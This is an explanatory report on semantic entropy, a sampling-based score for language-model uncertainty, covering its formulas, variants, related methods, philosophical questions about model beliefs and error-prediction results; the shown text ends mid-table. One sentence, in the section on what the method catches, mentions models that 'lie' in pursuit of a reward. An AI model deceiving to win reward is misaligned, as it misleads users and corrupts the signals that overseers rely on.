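# Semantic entropy: does predicting wrong answers show that it measures a language model's uncertainty?

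## How semantic entropy is computed

Semantic entropy is a score for how much a language model's answers to a question vary in meaning. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The score is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and highest when every answer has a different meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed it in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) revised it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*.

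People use semantic entropy to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, and it does this better than chance. Farquhar and colleagues took that success as a sign that language models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work had argued. This is a claim about the model, and it is stronger than the claim that varied answers are often wrong. This report calls it the uncertainty interpretation, the view that semantic entropy measures how uncertain the model is and not only how varied its samples are. Whether the evidence supports this view depends a good deal on how the score is computed.

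### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. The model uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the result with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data often mentions the footballer may give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. The name in "John Smith is a" doesn't suggest a particular continuation, so the probabilities may be spread almost evenly.

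Something then has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same question gets the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Either way the program appends the token to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is therefore a product, which Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of uncertainty methods, write in the usual way:

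$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the draw. The program divides every logit $z_i$ by a number $T$ and only then applies the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model can choose between only two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature $T = 1$. The probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.67 and 0.33 at $T = 2$, although the model and the question are the same. Any score computed from samples therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

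Farquhar and colleagues sample answers at temperature 1, keeping only the 50 most probable tokens and, of those, only the most probable ones that together make up 90 per cent of the probability. They also draw one answer at temperature 0.1, close to greedy decoding, to estimate the model's best attempt. They mark this extra answer right or wrong and compute the entropy from the other samples.

### Entropy over wordings, entropy over meanings

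For a set of outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one outcome is certain, 0.69 nats for a fair coin flip, and 2.30 nats for ten equally likely outcomes.

Before 2023, researchers applied this formula directly to a model's answers, counting each distinct string of words as an outcome. This treats differently worded answers as different outcomes even when they mean the same thing. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a hypothetical model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If "Rome" is replaced with "It's Paris", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94 because the three probabilities are unchanged, although nine answers in ten now name the same city. Counting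 the two Paris answers as one outcome lowers the entropy to 0.33.

Merging outcomes never raises entropy, so paraphrases always inflate the entropy computed over wordings. A model can name Paris in every answer and still get a high score. The error grows with answer length, because longer answers can be phrased in more ways.

### Sampling, grouping, summing

Computing semantic entropy takes three steps. First, the program samples $M$ answers to the question from the same model and prompt, changing only the random seed (the number that starts the random draws). Farquhar and colleagues use ten samples for answers about a sentence long. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a plain-language companion to the *Nature* paper, OATML, the Oxford group behind the method, suggests that about five are enough.

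The second step uses entailment to group the answers by meaning. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "It is Paris" entails "It is a city in France", but not the reverse, since Lyon is also a city in France. Two answers count as having the same meaning only if each entails the other. A second language model, the clustering judge, decides whether they do. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a fairly small model trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, which they prompted to say whether one answer entails the other. Both methods give the judge the question along with the answers, because the word "Paris" alone isn't a statement and entails nothing without the question.

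The grouping algorithm is greedy, meaning that it settles each answer in turn and never goes back:

1. The first answer opens the first cluster.
2. The judge compares the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster, in both directions.
3. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that cluster. If it matches none, it opens a new one.
4. The algorithm repeats this until no answers remain.

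Comparing each new answer with only one member of each cluster can reduce the number of comparisons. Ten answers that all agree need nine, while ten that all differ need 45, one for every possible pair. The shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. That is true of meanings, but a fallible judge's verdicts may not follow this rule, and Kuhn and colleagues concede that the clusters might depend on the order in which the answers are compared.

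Third, the program adds up the probabilities within each cluster $c$ and takes the entropy over clusters:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

An example shows how little there is to it. Ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and let six answers name Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, each in slightly different words. Over wordings the ten answers are ten outcomes and the entropy is 2.30 nats, the most that ten samples can give. Over meanings the clusters hold 6, 3 and 1 answers. Taking their shares as probabilities,

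$$SE = -(0.6 \log 0.6 + 0.3 \log 0.3 + 0.1 \log 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

This calculation doesn't use the right answer. If six answers had named Sydney and three Canberra, the score would still be 0.90, and if all ten had named Sydney, it would be zero, the lowest possible. The score is related to correctness only because models' answers tend to vary more on questions they get wrong.

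### Estimating the probability of a cluster

The formula requires the total probability of all possible ways of saying "Canberra". Nobody can list them all, so every implementation estimates the cluster probabilities from sampled answers, but the versions differ in how they do this.

The main version in the *Nature* paper uses the token probabilities, after a correction for length. A long answer has a lower probability than a short one simply because it multiplies together more numbers below one. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer 0.12. Farquhar and colleagues therefore replace the sum of the log-probabilities by their average over the answer's $N$ tokens:

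$$\log \tilde P(s \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Both answers now weigh 0.9. These weights are no longer the probabilities of anything, and three such answers in one cluster would add up to 2.7. A last step rescales the cluster totals so that they sum to one:

$$\hat P(C_i) = \frac{\tilde P(C_i)}{\sum_j \tilde P(C_j)}, \qquad SE(x) \approx -\sum_i \hat P(C_i) \log \hat P(C_i)$$

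If three sampled answers have weights 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the first two share a meaning, the cluster totals are 1.7 and 0.5. These rescale to 0.77 and 0.23, which gives an entropy of 0.54. Farquhar and colleagues interpret the choice to normalise for length as an assertion that an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. They acknowledge that this normalisation has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

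Discrete semantic entropy does not use token probabilities. It estimates a cluster's probability as the number of answers in the cluster divided by the number of samples, as in the Canberra example. For three answers, two of which agree, it gives 0.64, where the weighted version gave 0.54. Farquhar and colleagues introduced it because GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities at the time, and they found that it performs about as well. It is also easier to interpret, because the proportions converge on the true cluster probabilities at the chosen sampling settings as the number of samples grows. The length-normalised weights need not converge on the same values, since a cluster whose answers have a higher average probability per token gets extra weight beyond its share of the samples.

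Other papers use their own variants. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether discrete semantic entropy, computed from ten samples at temperature 1, is high or low. The classifier is meant to avoid the five- to tenfold increase in computation that repeated sampling requires. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the discrete score by $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of samples, so that it runs from 0 to 1. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) averages the negative log-probability of each sample's cluster over all the samples, without length normalisation or rescaling. The original 2023 formula also averaged negative log-probabilities, but over the clusters, counting each one once. According to OATML, the change to the 2024 formula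 gave much better results in practice.

All of these go by the name of semantic entropy, and their numbers are not interchangeable. Suppose the true cluster probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, every estimate recovers them exactly, and the samples fall in the same proportions:

| Version | What it computes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | Average of $-\log P$ over clusters, each counted once | 1.34 |
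| Farquhar and colleagues, main version | Entropy of rescaled cluster weights | 0.90 |
| Discrete, as in Kossen and colleagues | Entropy of cluster shares by counting | 0.90 |
| *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* | Discrete version divided by $\log k$, with $k = 10$ | 0.39 |
| *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* | Average of $-\log P$ over samples | 0.90 |

A ranking of questions within one study survives a change of scale. A threshold carried over from one study to another may not.

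### What the method is meant to catch

"Hallucination" now refers to nearly every kind of error a language model can make. Farquhar and colleagues address only one kind, which they call confabulation: answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, even though its instructions are identical.

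The definition leaves out several kinds of error that can look the same to a user. A model may be consistently wrong because its training data contained a mistake, such as a common misconception. It may "lie", as Farquhar and colleagues put it, in pursuit of a reward. It may also fail systematically at reasoning or at applying what it learned to new settings. Farquhar and colleagues hold that these errors have different mechanisms and need different remedies, and OATML warns users that semantic entropy won't catch them.

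This restriction is sensible, but it means repeated sampling can test only one of the two conditions in the definition, whether an answer is arbitrary. Checking whether the answer is wrong requires a reference answer. The Sotorasib question gets the same high score even when the model happens to give the correct answer, G12C. A wrong answer that the model repeats every time is by definition not a confabulation, so failing to flag it doesn't count as a miss for a confabulation detector. Such an answer would be a problem for the uncertainty interpretation only if the model was in some sense unsure of it anyway.

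### Other methods that compare samples

Semantic entropy is one of several sampling-consistency methods, which score an answer by how much repeated samples from the same model agree. The simplest of these methods predates semantic entropy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models reason through arithmetic and common-sense problems up to 40 times each, then discarded the reasoning and took a majority vote over the final answers. They did this to improve accuracy, but they also found, on a set of school mathematics problems, that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy. They proposed low agreement as a sign that the model has low confidence.

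The vote share and the entropy usually move together, but the entropy also depends on how the minority answers are divided. When ten samples split 6, 3 and 1, the vote share is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.90. When they split 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the vote share is still 0.6 but the entropy rises to 1.23.

Majority voting needs short final answers that a program can match exactly. For running prose, Manakul and colleagues built SelfCheckGPT, which checks each sentence of one main response against further samples, 20 in their experiments. They tried five ways of checking. One uses an entailment model to estimate how strongly each sample contradicts the sentence. Another prompts a language model to judge whether each sample supports the sentence, scores a yes as 0 and a no as 1, and averages the scores across samples. The other three measure textual similarity, word statistics, and agreement on automatically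 generated quiz questions. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of a particular text, whereas semantic entropy gives one score for a question.

Another group of methods replaces all-or-nothing clusters with degrees of similarity. Two answers can overlap in meaning without being equivalent, but the greedy algorithm must either merge them or treat them as unrelated. Graph methods make each answer a node, connect the nodes with edges weighted by similarity, and measure how weakly the graph is connected overall. Liang and colleagues list several such measures, including some based on the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which nodes are connected.

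Kernel Language Entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes this furthest. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) writes $W$ for the matrix of similarities between answers, $D$ for the diagonal matrix of each answer's total similarity to the rest, and $L = D - W$ for the Laplacian. One version of the method computes the heat kernel $K = e^{-tL}$, which describes how heat released at one node would spread through the graph in time $t$. It then scales $K$ so that its diagonal sums to one and takes the von Neumann entropy, which is the ordinary entropy formula applied to the matrix's eigenvalues. The entropy is low when one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, which means that the answers are similar in meaning, and it rises as the eigenvalues become more equal and the answers more dispersed.

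According to *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the measure equals semantic entropy when edges record only cluster membership. In the Canberra example, the matrix is then ten-by-ten, with 1/10 wherever two answers share a cluster and 0 elsewhere. Its non-zero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is again 0.90.

These methods also require different access to the model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, classes SelfCheckGPT as black-box because it uses only the text of the answers, and semantic entropy as grey-box because its main version uses token probabilities. The discrete variant of semantic entropy is also black-box, so anyone who can query a model can compute it.

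### Asking the model to judge its own answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) computed a score called P(True). They first had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). This method doesn't use a judge to compare samples.

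A second form of the prompt also lists several sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one of them. In an example from Kadavath and colleagues, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the ideas are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The model has to say whether Monroe is right. The five samples have a discrete semantic entropy of 1.33 nats whichever answer the model is asked about, but P(True) can be low for Monroe and high for Jefferson. P(True) can also be low for a wrong answer that the model gives every time, even though the entropy is then zero.

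The comparison in the *Nature* paper uses the second form, with up to 20 solved examples in the prompt, each labelled with whether the proposed answer was true. Unlike semantic entropy, this form of P(True) needs some questions with known answers. Kossen and colleagues point out that such a prompt in effect teaches the model that an answer is likely to be wrong when the samples vary widely. If the model learns this, P(True) depends on the same disagreement among samples that semantic entropy measures, so agreement between the two scores is weak evidence that either measures anything beyond that disagreement.

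## Four things "the model is uncertain" can mean

People who call a language model uncertain may be describing its answers, its chances of being right, what it has learned or what it believes. The literature does not consistently distinguish these meanings. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes uncertainty as a widely known but vaguely defined concept. It reports that some researchers tie confidence to a particular answer and uncertainty to the question alone, which would make P(True) a measure of confidence and semantic entropy a measure of uncertainty, while many others treat uncertainty as the lack of confidence.

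In the *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues interpret one score in four different ways. They define it by how much the answers vary in meaning and test it by how well it predicts wrong answers. They then attribute the errors it catches to a lack of knowledge, and they take a low score to show that the model is confident. This report calls these four senses variation, error, ignorance and doubt.

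| Reading of a high score | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Variation:** the model's samples differ in meaning | New samples at the same settings will differ about as much | Only a bad estimate, from too few samples or faulty clusters |
| **Error:** the answer is probably wrong | Wrong answers get higher scores than right ones | Wrong answers score no higher than right ones |
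| **Ignorance:** the model lacks the relevant knowledge | Supplying the missing fact lowers the score, and removing a known fact raises it | The score stays the same when the model's knowledge changes |
| **Doubt:** the model holds no firm belief | On the same questions the model hedges, abstains or turns down bets, however the question is worded | The model acts confidently where its samples disagree, or hesitates where they all agree |

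Variation is true by construction, and error is a claim about answers that needs no view of what goes on inside the model. The uncertainty interpretation needs ignorance or doubt. Any two of the four can come apart, as these invented cases show:

| Separates | Case | Variation | Error | Ignorance | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation and error | Asked for any prime number between 10 and 20, a model names 11, 13, 17 and 19 equally often | yes | no | no | no |
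| Variation and ignorance | Asked for the birth month of a poet missing from its training data, a model says March every time, yet turns down every bet on March | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Variation and doubt | Told to play a quiz contestant who guesses, a model names various cities as Australia's capital; in every other setting it says Canberra | yes | yes | no | no |
| Error and ignorance | A model has the figures and the method for a multiplication but drops the same digit every time, without hesitation | no | yes | no | no |
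| Error and doubt | Every text a model learned from gives the same wrong date for a battle, and the model relies on that date in everything it does | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ignorance and doubt | Asked how a coin will land tomorrow, a model that knows the coin is fair says heads half the time | yes | even odds | no | yes |

Semantic entropy is zero for the poet, the multiplication and the battle, just as it would be for a fact the model knows well. It is high for the primes, the contestant and the coin, where no knowledge is missing. We can't learn from invented cases how often such mismatches occur. If the four kinds of uncertainty nearly always occurred together in practice, the score could still be a good proxy for ignorance or doubt, but showing this would require evidence about ignorance or doubt, not only about errors.

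### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The coin and the poet illustrate an older distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the world itself, and learning more doesn't remove it. Shorinwa and colleagues give tomorrow's temperature as an example. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information could remove it. Their example is the seventh decimal of the square root of 2, which GPT-4o mini gave as 6 when it is 5. They attribute the error to missing training data. But rounding the root to seven places also gives a final digit of 6, so the model may have had the digits and misapplied them, and it is hard to tell which from the wrong answer alone.

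Farquhar and colleagues say that their analysis does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the method detects errors caused by a lack of knowledge. But they test it mostly on questions about settled facts, where chance in the world can't explain much of the variation in answers. Some of those questions may still have more than one acceptable answer.

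The usual way to separate the two kinds is to imagine all the models that the same training data could plausibly have produced, each with its own probability. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which $Y$ is the answer, $x$ the question, $\mathcal{D}$ the training data and $\theta$ one plausible model:

$$H[Y \mid x, \mathcal{D}] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[Y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I(Y; \Theta \mid x, \mathcal{D})$$

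The left side is the entropy of all the models' answers pooled. The first term on the right is the average entropy of each model's answers, and it counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The last term measures how much the models disagree, and it counts as epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose that none of the plausible models has learned the seventh decimal of the square root of 2. If each model spreads its answers evenly over the ten digits, the pooled entropy and each model's own entropy are both 2.30 nats. The formula classes all of it as aleatoric, although nothing about the digit is random. If each model instead always gives a single digit, and those digits are evenly spread across the models, the pooled entropy is still 2.30 nats but each model's own entropy is zero, so all of it is classed as epistemic. The models are equally ignorant in both cases, so "aleatoric" in the formula doesn't mean quite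 what it means in ordinary explanations.

Semantic entropy comes from a single model, which puts it in the aleatoric term. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, reach this result with a related formula that starts from the model actually in use. If $p_w$ is that model's distribution of answers and $p_{\tilde w}$ is another plausible model's, then

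$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\big[\mathrm{CE}(p_w; p_{\tilde w})\big] = H(p_w) + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, p_{\tilde w})\big]$$

The cross-entropy on the left is the total uncertainty. The entropy $H(p_w)$ is the aleatoric part, and the KL divergence, which measures how much the other models' answers differ from this one's, is the epistemic part. Estimating the epistemic part would require considering every possible setting of billions of parameters, so most work leaves it out. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) applies the same split to meanings and identifies the aleatoric part as semantic entropy.

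*Semantic Energy* (2025) concludes that semantic entropy fails to capture a lack of knowledge, since a wrong answer repeated in every sample scores zero. This is right about the formal epistemic term but too strong as a claim about ignorance, because a model that spreads its guesses evenly over ten digits is ignorant and gets the highest possible score.

The spread of one model's answers has also been labelled total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, depending on the paper and what it averages over. Kuhn and colleagues described the entropy of one model's outputs as its total uncertainty. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of dividing this entropy. The first averages over plausible models and counts the entropy that remains within each model as aleatoric. The second averages over clarified versions of the question and counts the entropy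 that remains for each version as epistemic, because clarifying the question has removed the ambiguity.

### Attempts to measure the parts separately

One approach is to compare several models. In an example from *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, the model Qwen3-8B writes three programs that all contain the same mistake, so its semantic entropy is zero. When these are pooled with programs from the rest of the ensemble, the five programs disagree, which flags the error. *CoE* (2026) points out that several models can each be consistent and still settle on different answers, which no single-model score can reveal. But separately developed models aren't a sample of the models that one training run could plausibly have produced. When two of them contradict each other, at least one is wrong, though concluding that a particular one lacks knowledge takes a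 further step.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, drop the two-way split. They cite an argument by Kirchhof and colleagues that the classical definitions "contradict each other and lose their meaning" in open-ended language tasks. Their own scheme has three components, and for each they vary one thing, hold the rest fixed and compute semantic entropy over the answers:

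- For input ambiguity, they put five paraphrases of the question to the model.
- For knowledge gaps, they put the question to five versions of the model, each fine-tuned on the same data with a different random seed.
- For decoding randomness, they sample five answers from one model to one wording.

Decoding randomness in this scheme is what other papers compute as semantic entropy. In one of Taparia and colleagues' examples, Gemma 3 27B correctly names John Astin as the voice of Gomez in the Addams Family cartoon when it always takes the most probable token, but it sometimes names Ted Cassidy under random sampling. They attribute the wrong answers to the sampling procedure, whereas Farquhar and colleagues would call them confabulations and attribute them to missing knowledge.

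Taparia and colleagues measured how well each component predicts errors. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Questions | Model | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
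| TriviaQA (trivia) | Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

The knowledge component predicts errors no better than chance on trivia, where missing facts ought to matter most. This is probably because the five versions share the gaps of the model they started from, and so make the same mistakes. The label "input ambiguity" is doubtful too. The paraphrases are meant to preserve the question's meaning, so a change of answer shows sensitivity to wording, which can happen even when the question is clear. Taparia and colleagues warn that the components overlap and don't add up to a total.

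### Whether sampled answers reveal degrees of belief

Whether a model can have doubts at all is a philosophical question that no decomposition of uncertainty settles. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, so someone who is 70 per cent sure of rain has a credence of 0.7 in it. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who ascribe confidence to models generally mean it literally. Many of these researchers want to train models to report their internal states honestly, which makes sense only if there is a state to report.

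Keeling and Street find it plausible that such states exist but consider the evidence inconclusive. Classifiers trained on a model's internal activations can distinguish true sentences from false ones better than chance, which suggests that the model carries information about truth. But the classifiers could also succeed if the model had something more like desires that happened to correlate with truth.

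Even if models have credences, repeated sampling may not measure them. How often a model gives an answer depends on the sampling settings, while a credence would presumably be stored in the model's weights. So if a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, its confidence may not be about 95 per cent, as people usually infer. Keeling and Street think one can avoid this distortion by sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1, the usual setting in training. Farquhar and colleagues use that temperature but exclude the least probable tokens, so they don't sample from the full distribution.

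The deeper objection is that even with the distortions removed, we would still need a reason to think that the frequencies reflect credences. Keeling and Street found no account of a mechanism connecting the two. They also doubt that adding up the probabilities of synonymous answers, as the main version of semantic entropy does, yields a credence. Some answers express a degree of confidence in their wording, such as "probably" or "unsure", and there is no obvious way to combine that with the probability of the words. For example, ten samples that all read "probably Canberra" would form one cluster and have zero semantic entropy, even though each answer expresses doubt.

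In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose a possible part of the missing mechanism. They take the share of samples in the largest cluster as the model's confidence, and call the model calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70 per cent of the questions where that share is 70 per cent. If it is right on only 60 per cent of them, lowering the probability of every wording of the leading answer on those questions would improve its predictions of text. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They conjecture that training finds such easy improvements, provided the model can tell from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed.

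They tested this in more than 650 evaluations, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. Nearly all models that were trained only to predict text and answered directly were well calibrated. Models that had further training or reasoned before answering often were not.

This gives frequencies a principled link to accuracy, which supports the error reading. It supports the doubt reading less, because the mechanism requires a model to have information about which answers it will give, but not about which are true. Calibration is also an average over questions. A model could give its most common answer 70 per cent of the time on two equal-sized groups of questions, be right on all of one group and 40 per cent of the other, and still count as perfectly calibrated.

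### The case for attributing beliefs

A different test comes from interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs predicts its behaviour well enough, whatever its internal workings. Smolin and Wilder (2026) applied this test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, which asked for probabilities, decisions or responses to bets.

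They then tried to explain all 16 responses with one hidden number per case, $z$, between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$ they assumed that

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A higher $z$ must always make a "yes" more likely, as a stronger belief should. Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from a model's probability answers and used it to predict its decisions, and then did the reverse. For highly capable models the predictions put between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, and weaker models did much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

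This is good evidence that something belief-like organises the behaviour of strong models, at least in problems with two possible answers. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. They didn't test semantic entropy, and one of their findings complicates its use. They had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the reported probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If a model reaches a firm but different conclusion in each of ten samples, the disagreement between them is a poor measure of how confident the model was in any one conclusion.

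Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can identify stable beliefs, and look for them in a model's internal activations instead. They propose four standards for a belief-like representation, each a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** it matches the truth on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded.
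- **Uniformity:** it works the same way across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

Accuracy isn't enough because other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any practical test set. Their earlier work examined a classifier that picked out true sentences with over 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. Semantic entropy is a score computed from outputs and not an internal representation, but the same point applies. Success at predicting errors is the same kind of evidence as accuracy, and it doesn't test the other three standards.

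The most direct evidence on whether models use their confidence comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, adding the option to abstain the second time. The models' confidence in the first round predicted when they would abstain in the second, even after allowing for how hard each question was. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also altered the internal activations to raise or lower confidence, and abstention fell or rose accordingly. This intervention did not cleanly isolate confidence, because they found what to alter by contrasting questions according to the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The alteration therefore partly encoded the tendency to abstain.

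Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer options and from the models' own ratings, not from the spread of free-form samples. The ratings were worse than the option probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they still helped to predict abstention in all four models after controlling for those probabilities. A measure can therefore carry information about a model's doubt that a better predictor of its errors lacks, so a ranking of methods by AUROC is not a ranking by how well they measure doubt.

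## The argument from error prediction

The main evidence that semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty is that it tends to be higher on questions the model gets wrong. Researchers usually measure this tendency by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of errors caught against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half.

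### Counting pairs

Match every wrong answer with every right one. A pair counts 1 if the wrong answer has the higher score, 0 if the right answer does, and ½ if the scores are equal. The AUROC is the average over all pairs. For $n_w$ wrong answers with scores $u_i$ and $n_r$ right answers with scores $v_j$,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_w n_r}\sum_i \sum_j \Big( \mathbf{1}[u_i > v_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[u_i = v_j] \Big)$$

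Suppose a model answers seven questions, and a program computes discrete semantic entropy from ten samples for each. The four right answers score 0, 0, 0.33 and 0.90, and the three wrong ones score 0, 0.67 and 1.23. That makes twelve pairs:

| Wrong answer's score | against 0 | against 0 | against 0.33 | against 0.90 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
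| 1.23 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The AUROC is 8/12, or about 0.67. Three of the four lost points come from the wrong answer that scored zero, an error the model repeated in all ten samples.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling them all would leave it at 0.67, so it doesn't show what a score of 0.90 means. A score can rank answers usefully even when its raw values are very inaccurate as probabilities. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) rescaled GPT-4o's semantic entropy to run from 0 to 1 and treated the result as a probability. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy on three datasets was 0.67. They then fitted a curve that changes the scores without reversing their order, and the gap fell to 0.05.

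### The 2024 experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used five datasets, which made 30 combinations of dataset and model with 400 test questions each. The datasets covered five kinds of question: trivia, general knowledge based on Wikipedia passages, life sciences, real Google searches, and school arithmetic. Some datasets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld the passages because the models made too few errors when given them.

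GPT-4 compared the separate answer, drawn at temperature 0.1, with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong. The entropy came from the other ten samples. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the results were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with solved examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy, which treats each wording as a separate outcome | 0.691 |
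| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

An AUROC of 0.790 means that about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer is in the wrong order. The average AUROC for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The trained classifier was a logistic regression that learned from questions with known answers to predict whether the model would be right.

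The comparison with naive entropy is more informative than semantic entropy's AUROC alone. Both methods use the same samples, but grouping the answers by meaning raises the AUROC by 0.10. So the variation that predicts errors is largely variation in meaning, and differences in wording mostly add noise.

### Results with newer models

These models are now old, but later studies have found similar figures for factual questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested five models released in 2024 and 2025 on 539 questions that people had confirmed each have a single right answer. It also asked each model to state the probability that its answer was correct.

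| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 0.807 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 0.804 | 0.723 |
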